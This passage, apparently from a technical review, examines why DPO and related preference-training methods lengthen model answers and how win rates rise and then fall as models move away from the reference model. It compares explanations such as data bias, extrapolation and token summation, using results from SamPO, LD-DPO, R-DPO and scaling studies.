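In the PairRM run with ordinary DPO, nearly all the improvement came before answers became much longer. The first round raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 23.8% while adding only 47 characters. The next two rounds added 466 characters, and the rate rose to 24.2% and then fell to 22.3%. The raw win rate still rose over those two rounds, from 20.4% to 23.4%. With IPO, the length-controlled rate fell in both later rounds, from 23.8% to 20.1%, as answers grew by more than 1,000 characters.

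One proposed reason for such declines is reuse of the same prompts. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that length-controlled win rate fell in the third round, both for its own method and for one using a language model as the judge, and suggests that new prompts might help. But the PairRM runs used a different portion of UltraFeedback each round, so prompt reuse cannot fully explain the declines.

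Liu and colleagues' results are more favourable to repeated training. After one round, their model had a length-controlled win rate of about 30% against GPT-4 Preview. After three, the rate was 45.5% without the length penalty and 50.5% with it. The raw rates were 57.6% and 50.3%, respectively, so the unpenalised model looked better only before the correction for length. (The paper's text gives the unpenalised model's length-controlled rate as 12%, but its results table has 45.5%, and 12 is the gap in percentage points between that and the raw rate.)

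Other tests make even the improvement over rounds less certain. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the model scored 22.1% after one round of training, 18.1% after three rounds without the penalty and 20.7% after three rounds with it. On MT-Bench, the same three models scored 6.50, 6.41 and 7.02. The penalised model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Liu and colleagues say the very long answers contain meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning.

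Yuan and colleagues report only raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, so it is harder to tell how much their model improved. The win rates rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% as the answers more than doubled in length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models to an SFT baseline by a growing margin. This supports GPT-4's judgments, but people also tend to favour longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains.

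The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that better answers don't have to be longer. SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.9% after the first DPO training to 14.2%, while answers grew by 71%. PFP did slightly better, at 15.2%, with answers less than half as long as SPA's.

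## Why does a small length gap in the data become a large one in the output?

In HH, the chosen answers are only about 4 tokens longer than the rejected ones, yet a model trained on them with DPO can write answers about 80 tokens longer than either. Researchers have offered three main explanations. The model may learn annotators' slight preference for long answers from the labels. It may also extrapolate beyond the lengths annotators saw, since the data contain no information about much longer answers. Or the cause may be DPO's implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can accumulate more of it. These explanations are compatible, and most experiments affect more than one of the proposed causes.

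### Bias in the data

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, gives the simplest version of this explanation. DPO raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, so if the chosen answers are systematically longer, training encourages the model to write more. This correctly predicts that responses get longer, and it also predicts that they grow more when the length gap in the data is wider.

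The amount of growth is harder to explain, since a model that only imitated the chosen answers would stop at their mean length. DPO can go further because, when β is small, the factor e^(r/β) in its ideal solution can turn a weak preference into a large change in behaviour.

For a rough estimate, suppose that only length influenced the HH labels, and that the two answers in a pair vary in length independently. The reward per token that best fits the labels is then roughly the data length gap divided by the variance of the lengths, or 3.9 / 74² ≈ 0.0007. An answer 100 tokens longer than the other would get 0.07 more reward and win only 52% of comparisons. But dividing 0.07 by β = 0.1 gives 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, the ideal model would double the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's.

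If the reference model's answers vary in length about as much as those in the data, mean length grows by roughly the gap divided by β. For HH, that is 8 tokens at β = 0.5, 39 at 0.1 and 78 at 0.05, and the dataset's long right tail would raise all three figures. For TL;DR at β = 0.1, the estimate is 27 tokens, compared with an excess of about 38 if summaries doubled in length. Dividing the gap by β can therefore produce growth of about the right size, although the gap alone cannot take answers past the length of the chosen ones.

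This calculation describes the ideal solution, which a model may not reach in one pass over the data. Its prediction is also far off for R-DPO. A penalty of 0.01 per token is about 14 times the estimated reward for length, so the ideal R-DPO model would write much less than the SFT model. Park and colleagues found that the trained R-DPO model wrote slightly more. Either training stops well short of the ideal solution, or something besides the data gap makes answers longer.

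### Extrapolation beyond the data

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. They took models trained at β = 0.1 with different length penalties and regressed each model's implicit reward on answer length, both for the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset and for answers the model had written itself. On the dataset answers, they found little or no relation, except for a negative one under a strong length penalty. On the models' own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68.

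"Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization" concludes that DPO shares RLHF's weakness on answers unlike those in the training data. The paper argues that a DPO model is the optimal solution for its own implicit reward, so if the model exploits length, the reward must favour length somewhere. The reward doesn't favour length on the dataset's answers, so it must do so on answers outside the data.

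However, implicit reward would tend to rise with length in the models' own answers even if the models had no preference for length. A model tends to pick tokens to which it now gives a higher probability than the reference model does. Averaged over its own answers, the implicit reward is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which grows with answer length.

Dataset answers have no such upward drift. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the average implicit reward of chosen answers should be negative. The reference model has usually trained on those answers, so they resemble samples from it. Their probability therefore tends to fall as the new model moves away from the reference model.

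The share of variance that length explains also depends on how much the lengths vary. If length explained 10% of the variance in one set of answers, doubling the spread of lengths while keeping everything else the same would raise the share to about 31%. DPO models write answers of more varied length than those in the data. The 30–46% range also includes models trained with the length penalty, which kept answers close to their original length, so reward and length can be strongly related without much length inflation.

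A better test would score answers written by the reference model instead of the DPO model, at lengths both within and beyond the range of the data. The automatic drift in reward is downward for these answers, so a reward that rose with length would be good evidence that the DPO model had extrapolated a preference for long answers.

### Why the loss permits unseen answers

Rafailov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect problems outside the data. A preference dataset covers a tiny share of the answers a model could write, and the DPO loss depends only on answers in the dataset. Minimizing this loss amounts to fitting a logistic regression with far more unknowns than observations, so many different models can fit the same pairs equally well. Some of these models put most of their probability on answers that nobody has judged.

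The example has one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. Suppose the reference model makes all three equally likely. The dataset contains two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards. A model that gives A and B a 50% probability each meets this condition, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%. Rafailov and colleagues take this to the limit, where C has all the probability.

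The data includes the contradiction so that the loss has a minimum. If the data contained only "A beat B", DPO could keep lowering the loss by making A ever more likely relative to B. With or without the contradiction, the loss doesn't constrain C's probability. Probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% for A, B and C give the same loss as 8%, 1% and 91%, because A is eight times as likely as B in both cases.

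To test whether training ends up in such places, Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree in which a recurrent neural network makes three choices in a row, each from three options. They fine-tuned the network on three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data, often concentrating it on a few. The DPO results were noisy, and in some runs the preferred path kept much of its probability. Every path in the tree has the same length, so the experiment can't show whether probability tends to move to longer answers.

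The theory has the same limitation. C could be long or short, and almost every short answer a language model could write is also missing from the dataset. The argument explains why the loss fails to rule out very long answers, but not why training moves towards them. That must have another cause, such as a slight preference for length in the data that the model extrapolates beyond the data.

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues describe a mechanism that could favour length more directly. They treat each token as a decision whose value includes an estimate of how good the possible continuations are, even when none of them appear in the data. As β falls, this estimate approaches the value of the single most promising continuation, so it becomes more optimistic. The token that ends an answer has no continuation, so its value includes no such estimate. If the estimates ran too high, the model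 would tend to keep writing, especially at small β, which would fit the longer answers that Park and colleagues found there. This is an interpretation of DPO, and the appendix reports no measurements of the estimates.

Raheja and Pochhi describe a related result that a method like DPO is guaranteed to reach the best model only if the training data covers the answers that any model might write. Reinforcement learning samples new answers during training, so it needs coverage only of the best model's answers. This helps explain why a fixed dataset may fail to correct overlong answers, but it doesn't imply that DPO will produce them. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, also makes answers longer.

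### Adding up over tokens

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05 relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, each token adds 0.005 to the reward, regardless of the answer's length. An 80-token answer gets a reward of 0.40 and a 76-token answer gets 0.38, so the longer answer has a margin of 0.02 and an implied 50.5% chance of being preferred. A 160-token answer gets 0.80, which gives it a margin of 0.40 over the 80-token answer and an implied 60% chance of being preferred.

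When the chosen answer is much longer, DPO can lower the loss by making all tokens slightly more likely, without learning what made the answer good. But this also raises the loss on pairs in which the rejected answer is longer, which are common in HH. At the start of training, when all pairs have the same weight, the two effects cancel except for the average difference in length, which is the data length gap. Summing over tokens therefore doesn't by itself explain why answers would grow when the gap is zero. That would require long chosen answers to affect the model more than long rejected ones.

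Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that they do. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that

(size of the derivative for chosen) / (size of the derivative for rejected) = π(rejected) / π(chosen).

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 0.5, adding 80 tokens makes an answer about 10²⁴ times less likely. When the chosen answer is longer, it is therefore far less likely than the rejected one, and Liu and colleagues infer that training concentrates on making it more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, training concentrates on suppressing it, which does not necessarily make the chosen answer more likely. They conclude that the model learns to write at length from the first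 kind of pair and does not learn brevity equally strongly from the second.

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't describe what happens in training, which adjusts the model's parameters rather than the probabilities themselves. A small change in the parameters changes an answer's probability in proportion to how large it already is. This factor exactly cancels the ratio above. With respect to the parameters, the gradient for one pair is

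−β × σ(−margin) × ( gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected) ),

so both answers have the same weight. A long answer can still have more influence because its log-probability has more terms, but this applies equally to chosen and rejected answers.

### Discounting the extra tokens

LD-DPO, the method Liu and colleagues derived, can be informative even if the argument behind it is flawed. In each pair, it counts the longer answer's tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer, and multiplies the log-probability of every later token by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 ignores the extra tokens.

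The LD-DPO paper compares LD-DPO with DPO on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, trained on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. The base models were first fine-tuned on example conversations. According to the abstract, LD-DPO's answers were 10–40% shorter than DPO's; the reported lengths on AlpacaEval 2 show reductions of 8–39%. LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate for all six models.

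An ablation on Llama 3 8B Instruct tests Liu and colleagues' claim that long chosen answers are the main cause of length inflation. If they were, discounting the extra tokens only in chosen answers should shorten the output much more than discounting them only in rejected answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the two changes had almost the same effect, reducing the average answer from 393 tokens under ordinary DPO to 352 and 351 respectively. Doing both reduced it to 308. On MT-Bench, the change to rejected answers had the larger effect, cutting 40 tokens compared with 21.

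This may be because long rejected answers also give DPO an easy way to lower the loss. The model can fit such a pair by making many tokens in the long answer slightly less likely, which weakens the training signal to make the short chosen answer more likely. Discounting the extra tokens strengthens that signal. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss the ablation, although it fits poorly with their emphasis on chosen answers elsewhere.

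They also propose a length-sensitivity coefficient, defined as 1 minus the weight that gives the best results. It is 0.7 for Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and they take the lower value to mean that a more capable model is less sensitive to length. By the same definition, Qwen2 7B Instruct has a coefficient of 0.4. But the coefficient doesn't track how much DPO lengthened answers. On AlpacaEval 2, answers grew by 8% for the Llama 2 chat model, 21% for Llama 3 and 17% for Qwen2, so the model with the highest coefficient had the smallest increase. Because the coefficient is chosen for benchmark performance, it probably reflects how much useful information the extra tokens carry as well as any sensitivity to length.

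### Down-sampling the tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the sum more directly in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as there are in the shorter one, and computes the longer answer's implicit reward from that sample alone. For a pair with answers of 160 and 80 tokens, it uses 80 from each. In the worked example above, both answers would then score 0.40 and the margin would be zero. SamPO leaves the pairs and their labels unchanged, so it is a fairly direct intervention on the summation.

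Lu and colleagues argue that when the chosen answer is longer, DPO's sum over tokens overstates the reward and gives the pair too much influence on training. Only part of this follows from the gradient. A longer answer contributes more token terms, but a larger margin lowers the pair's weight, σ(−margin), which reduces its influence.

Their first experiment shows that the sum matters a great deal in extreme data. They made two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each, one where the chosen answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B SFT, an open instruction-following model, on each subset and on the full data. The table gives the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks, which was 49.7% before preference training.

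| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| Full UltraFeedback | 52.0% | 52.8% |

DPO badly damaged the model when the chosen answers were always shorter. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 37% to 6%. SamPO avoided most of the damage with the same pairs and labels, so the labels alone cannot have caused it. But the SamPO model's average score was no better than the starting model's, which suggests that it learned little of use from those pairs. Because the experiment measured accuracy rather than length, it supports the idea that summing over tokens can mislead training but doesn't show how much it lengthens answers.

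In the comparison on the full data, Tulu 2 SFT averaged 262 tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2. After DPO it averaged 372, an increase of 42%, and an existing public DPO version averaged 382. Lu and colleagues describe the increase as 40–45%. SamPO averaged 339 tokens, so down-sampling removed 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added, or 30%.

Lu and colleagues also found that DPO's answers became longer over three epochs of training, and that they grew more in an iterative version that updates the reference model during training. With SamPO, length stayed fairly stable while test performance improved. Since SamPO's answers were still 29% longer than the starting model's, down-sampling seems to have restrained later growth more than the initial rise.

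Results from another variant are a reason for caution about the 30% figure. Instead of sampling tokens, this variant averages the log-ratio over each answer's tokens and multiplies both averages by the mean length of the two answers. Like sampling, it gives neither answer an advantage from having more tokens, but it removed 81% of DPO's growth, with responses averaging only 283 tokens. The scale of the reward may explain some of the difference. For answers of 160 and 80 tokens, sampling in effect multiplies each average log-ratio by 80, while the other variant multiplies it by 120. With sampling, the model must therefore change more per token to reach the same margin, much as it would with a smaller β. This means the growth that remains under SamPO can't be used to measure how much the other explanations contribute.

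### Mixed results elsewhere

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia 2.8B on the two datasets that Park and colleagues used. On HH, the DPO model's answers averaged 250 tokens, about three times the mean length of the chosen answers. This independently confirms that DPO can greatly inflate length on HH. SamPO reduced the average to 113 tokens and raised the win rate against the SFT model from 74% to 83%. If the SFT model's answers averaged about 80 tokens, like the chosen answers it trained on, SamPO removed about four-fifths of the length DPO added.

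On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54, although the chosen summaries average only 38. The iterative versions had the expected order, with 67 tokens for DPO and 50 for SamPO. If summation were the main cause of inflation on this dataset, down-sampling should not have made the summaries longer. Random variation between training runs and the change in reward scale could each be part of the reason.

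Liu and colleagues tested SamPO on their six models as well. The table gives mean tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned base | 220 | 266 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | 167 | 235 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned base | 173 | 204 | 187 | 155 |
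| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 399 | 356 |

SamPO's answers were shorter than DPO's every time, but it removed only 9% of the growth in length for Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 59% for Qwen2 7B Instruct. The results also depend on the test. On MT-Bench, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's for both Qwen2 7B Instruct (343 tokens against 321) and the Llama 2 chat model (390 against 368). Ordinary DPO had shortened the Qwen2 model's answers on that benchmark from 359 tokens.

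LD-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than the starting model's in all six cases, so LD-DPO does more than undo the length DPO adds. The extra tokens of a long chosen answer may contain useful detail, and LD-DPO discounts that detail along with any advantage from length alone. Its shorter answers are weaker evidence for the summation account than SamPO's, because SamPO samples tokens from the whole longer answer and doesn't favor its beginning.

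### Which explanations can these experiments separate?

SamPO and DPO train on identical pairs, so the data cannot explain why SamPO produces shorter answers. This is good evidence that the way DPO adds up rewards contributes to length inflation on UltraFeedback and probably on HH. The size of the contribution varies widely, and the TL;DR result shows that it may be absent on some data.

These experiments do not show that summation can cause inflation without a bias in the data. Chosen answers are longer on average in all of the full datasets, and the worked example shows how a sum can amplify such a bias. Down-sampling would reduce growth whether the sum was an independent cause or only an amplifier. To tell these apart, an experimenter could balance the data so that chosen and rejected answers have the same mean length overall but still differ in length within each pair. If DPO still lengthened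 answers, inflation would not require a preference for length in the labels.

There is a moderately strong case that extrapolation doesn't fully explain the growth in length. DPO and SamPO lack the same information about very long answers, yet models trained with them produce answers of different lengths, so missing data alone cannot determine how much length grows. Length also kept growing in some iterative runs, even though their training pairs included the model's latest long answers. But extrapolation could still account for much of the growth on fixed data. SamPO may give the model a weaker preference for length, which the model then extrapolates beyond the lengths in the training pairs.

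R-DPO and changes in β do little to distinguish the explanations, because under all of them a length penalty should shorten answers and a smaller β should lengthen them. The penalty counteracts a bias in the labels, offsets the advantage of a longer sum, and leaves less of a preference for length to extrapolate. Lowering β strengthens the effect of any length bias in the reward and, according to the appendix by Rafailov and colleagues, makes the model's estimates for unseen continuations more optimistic.

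Adding very long, poor answers to the data as rejected ones would test extrapolation more directly. This would widen the range of lengths the loss covers, but it would also lower the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers. The experimenter would therefore have to adjust other pairs to restore the original gap, then compare the result with ordinary DPO on a dataset of the same size. If length growth fell sharply, the lack of such answers in the original data would be an important part of the cause.

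## What do scaling studies of over-optimisation show about length?

In the dialogue run that Park and colleagues tracked through training, the win rate peaked within a tenth of an epoch, but answers kept getting longer. The early peak may be due to over-optimisation, where moving further from the reference model lowers quality whether or not length changes. Testing this requires many runs that move different distances from the reference model, and the 2024 scaling study by Rafailov and colleagues includes such runs.

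The study compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which it calls direct alignment algorithms. It trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) with seven values of β, for 63 combinations of loss, size and β. After supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, each model had one epoch of preference training on the same dataset. Rafailov and colleagues tested the models at four evenly spaced checkpoints during the epoch and again at the end. At each test, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate was the proxy for true quality, and KL divergence measured how much optimisation had taken place. A run with a small β has a wide KL budget, meaning that training allows the model to move far from its starting point.

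### Quality rises and then falls

For all three losses, the win rates formed a hump when plotted against KL divergence. Models that had moved a moderate distance did best, and those that had moved furthest did worse. The same thing happened within single runs. With wide KL budgets, models reached their best win rate after about 25% of the data and then declined as KL divergence kept rising. (One appendix caption has "low" budgets where the main text has wide ones, most likely a slip.)

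The decline began a quarter of the way through an epoch, at about step 180, soon after the learning rate stopped rising at step 150. The checkpoints were far apart, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later.

The pattern recurs across dozens of runs, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. GPT-4's bias towards long answers is a more serious concern. If summaries lengthened as models moved further from the reference model, this bias would have raised the win rates after the peak, and the real decline would be steeper than the measured one. The bias would then make the rise and fall in win rates stronger evidence of over-optimisation, unless the summaries grew so long that GPT-4 began to score them lower.

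The three losses differ in what they do once the model ranks a pair correctly by a comfortable margin. Writing m for the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, they are

DPO: −log σ(m)  SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)  IPO: (m − 1)².

At a margin of 3, the DPO loss is 0.05 and still falling slowly, the SLiC loss is zero, and the IPO loss is 4. Only IPO pulls such a pair back towards a margin of 1. DPO and SLiC performed alike, while IPO moved less from the reference model at the same β and over-optimised less. Since SLiC stops increasing the margin at 1 and still declined much as DPO did, reducing large margins may matter more than merely not increasing them.

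Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model had low win rates, moved much further from the reference model than the others at the same β, and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less and, with IPO, did so little or not at all. All sizes used the same learning rate, so part of the gap could be because that rate suited the larger models better.

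The usual training statistics don't show developers when a model has reached its peak and training should stop. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's win rate and either its loss or how accurately its implicit reward ranked the pairs. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two runs of Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with different values of β and the learning rate scaled as 1/β. From the first epoch on, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, yet the run with the smaller β had about three to four times the KL divergence per token. This can happen because halving β while doubling the gap between the model's log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged.

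### A formula from reinforcement learning

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of PPO and best-of-n sampling with GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and the labels trained smaller proxy reward models. As PPO pushed a language model towards higher proxy scores, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curve that fitted best was

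R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL.

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues call these constants α and β, which are unrelated to the α in R-DPO and the β in DPO.

The peak follows from the slope of the curve, which is a − b − b log d. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the best distance is

d* = exp(a/b − 1).

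When b is positive, the gain rises until d reaches d* and then falls. Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gain of b × d*. The gain falls to zero when log d = a/b. At that point, d is e times d*, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Suppose that a = 12 and b = 5 (invented values), with the gain measured in percentage points of win rate. Then d* = exp(1.4) ≈ 4.06, so the gain peaks at 20 points, at a KL divergence of about 16. It falls to 13 points at a KL divergence of 64 and to zero at about 121. The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering b from 5 to 4 would move it from 16 to 55, so a modest error in the fit could badly mislead anyone using the formula to decide when to stop.

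Rafailov and colleagues report that the formula fits their win rates well, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, had about the same error as the formula. Most of the improvement therefore comes from taking the square root, and these fits give little support for the logarithm. Gao and colleagues had found that a quadratic in d, d(a − bd), suited best-of-n sampling, while the logarithmic version suited PPO. We cannot tell from the DPO win rates whether DPO is more like best-of-n sampling or PPO.

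The formula also needs adjusting for win rates. It gives zero at d = 0, which is right for a gain in reward but wrong for a win rate, since the SFT model already beats some of the dataset's summaries. So either the fit includes an added constant or it holds only away from zero. Gao and colleagues warn that the logarithmic version probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

Model size mattered a great deal for DPO, but when Gao and colleagues held the reward model fixed, language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The likely reason for the difference is that PPO uses separate networks for writing and scoring, while DPO uses one network for both. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models led to higher gold scores. Enlarging a DPO model also enlarges its implicit reward model, which may be the main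 reason that size helps in DPO.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best KL budget must also depend on the number of comparisons, because a reward learned from a limited number of them is only as good as those comparisons. All the Pythia runs used the same dataset, so their fitted constants may not carry over to a larger or smaller one.

### Is the hump a side effect of longer answers?

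KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a model that only writes more will move to the right on these plots. In the invented example, if a model at the peak doubled the length of its summaries while its divergence per token stayed the same, its KL divergence would rise from 16 to 33. The formula would then predict a loss of 1.5 points, even if readers thought the longer summaries were just as good. Increases in length could therefore distort the hump in these curves.

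Longer answers probably did not create the hump by stretching the horizontal axis. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the average fall in log-probability of chosen answers from held-out data, which approximates a KL divergence in the opposite direction. These answers stay the same length however long the model's own become, and the win rate still rose and then fell. Longer answers might nonetheless have caused some of the fall in quality.

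A common concern about DPO is that it lowers the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. This plot also shows that models whose chosen answers had become less likely had higher win rates, up to a point. Beyond that point, further drops in probability went with lower win rates.

### Reliance on length in small and large models

Rafailov and colleagues then repeated the regression of implicit reward on length that Park and colleagues had run on a single model size. For each size and checkpoint, they took the model's own summaries of held-out posts and fitted

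log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) = γ × length + error,

and plotted R², the share of the variance in the log-ratio that length explains. Multiplying the log-ratio by β to get the implicit reward would not change R², so runs with different β are comparable in this respect.

Length explained much more of the variance in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. The study's hypothesis is that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features that help it fit the preferences, such as length. Liu and colleagues drew a similar link between capability and length sensitivity from LD-DPO, though their coefficient did not track how much longer answers became.

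The result for KL budgets is consistent with the earlier finding that a smaller β, which gives a wider budget, makes answers longer, because R² measures how closely the reward tracks length, not how long the answers are. In the made-up figures below, length has a larger effect on reward in one model than in the other, but explains a smaller share of the variation in reward. Summary length has a standard deviation of 14 tokens in both models.

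| | Large β, small budget | Small β, wide budget |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio gained per extra token | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Variance due to length | 0.49 | 4.41 |
| Variance due to everything else | 0.51 | 11.9 |
| R² | 49% | 27% |

With the small β, each extra token adds three times as much to the log-ratio, and that model could easily write longer summaries. But its other preferences have grown even more, so length accounts for a smaller share of the total. This would also fit the dialogue run, where most of the growth in length came at the very start. If a model learns about length first and subtler features later, R² should be highest at the early checkpoints, which have low KL divergence.

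Some of R² arises automatically, because each token of a model's own answer adds a positive amount to the log-ratio on average. For small changes, that amount is the KL divergence per token, k, and its variance is about 2k. If tokens contribute independently, and summaries have mean length L and variance V, then

R² ≈ kV / (kV + 2L).

For summaries averaging 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 14, this gives 20% when k is 0.1 and 33% when k is 0.2. The automatic part grows with KL divergence, but Rafailov and colleagues measured a higher R² at small budgets, so the budget effect is probably real and may be larger than it looks. The size effect is less certain, because the smallest model also moved furthest at a given β, and the automatic part alone would give it a higher R² in that comparison.

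The printed regression has no constant term, which adds a little more doubt. If the fit also omitted it, R² could depend on the average log-ratio as well as on how the log-ratio varies with length, and some statistical software would report an inflated R².

### Does a length penalty prevent the decline?

Rafailov and colleagues found that penalising length did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, although it should have if longer answers were the cause. They compared ordinary DPO with R-DPO, which adds the penalty, across KL budgets, and performance rose and then fell with both. R-DPO had higher win rates after correction for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO over part of the KL range. The study suggests that the penalty may even have made over-optimisation worse.

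The decline can therefore occur without extra length, although extra length may still add to it. Something else must go wrong as these models move away from the reference model. This is consistent with the theoretical argument that the loss does not constrain the probability of answers outside the training data, since bad answers there can be of any length.

The result also helps explain why R-DPO kept improving in the dialogue runs after ordinary DPO had stalled, perhaps only because it moved more slowly and had not yet reached its peak. R-DPO does peak in the summarisation runs, where the comparison is by KL divergence. Applying this to dialogue means inferring from one dataset to another, but it makes over-optimisation a more plausible explanation for the early stall than the dialogue evidence alone did.

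There is less reason to believe that the penalty makes over-optimisation worse. At the same total KL divergence, a model that writes shorter summaries has changed more per token. A KL divergence of 30 is 0.39 per token for a 76-token summary and 0.75 for a 40-token one. An R-DPO model may therefore look over-optimised at a lower KL divergence simply because its answers are short. This illustrates why Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. GPT-4's preference for length could also mislead, because it would hide some of the decline in ordinary DPO's longer summaries but none of the decline in R-DPO's.

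In a later experiment, reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed any mismatch between the judge and the labels by using one reward model both to label the TL;DR pairs and to score the trained models' summaries. If this reward model gives longer summaries higher scores, then length is part of how the experiment defines quality. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for two epochs. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants meant to restrain it, including DPO with a length penalty, did best after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. This decline cannot be explained by differences between GPT-4's judgments and those of the original annotators.

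The same study shows how much the choice of judge affects whether a length penalty appears to help. The figures are win rates against the chosen answers in HH, after one epoch at β = 0.05.

| Judge | DPO | DPO with length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4 | 71.1% | 58.0% |

The penalty gained 2 points with one judge and lost 13 with the other. GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers simply for being longer, or the shorter answers may have left out useful content. Either way, GPT-4 win rates are a weak basis for ranking DPO against R-DPO. The finding that both eventually decline is much better supported, since it holds with either kind of judge.

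### Newer and larger models

Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models larger than 6.9 billion parameters. But they found the same trade-off between KL divergence and win rate with another model and dataset, when they trained Gemma 2 2B on HH with DPO and SLiC.

Later studies find over-optimisation in newer models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR with LoRA at β = 0.01. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those it wrote before preference training 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The first test came after a full epoch, so an earlier, higher peak could have gone unnoticed.

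Pipano and colleagues also tracked the probability of each chosen answer. Of the answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch. The lost probability has to go to other answers, so long training evidently keeps moving it to them. The win rates alone don't show whether those answers were longer.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also used LoRA to train models on UltraFeedback, and compared them with their starting points on AlpacaEval 2. The DPO win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. They say this happened with every base model they tried, which included three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the larger Yi-34B-Chat, but their discussion of the curves names only the smaller ones. The checkpoint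 with the lowest validation loss was again not the best model.

The peak came much later in these runs than in the Pythia ones, after epochs of training rather than a fraction of one. LoRA trains far fewer weights, which could slow the drift from the reference model, and the data and settings also differ. The 25% figure is best read as a result for those Pythia runs, and is of little use for deciding when to stop training another model.

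*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used still larger models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, to examine how performance varies with the likelihood a model assigns to answers. A quadratic curve fit the results with 24% less error than a straight line at 7 billion parameters and 26% less at 35 billion. Adding a term always improves a fit somewhat, but reductions this large at both scales suggest that the relationship is curved.

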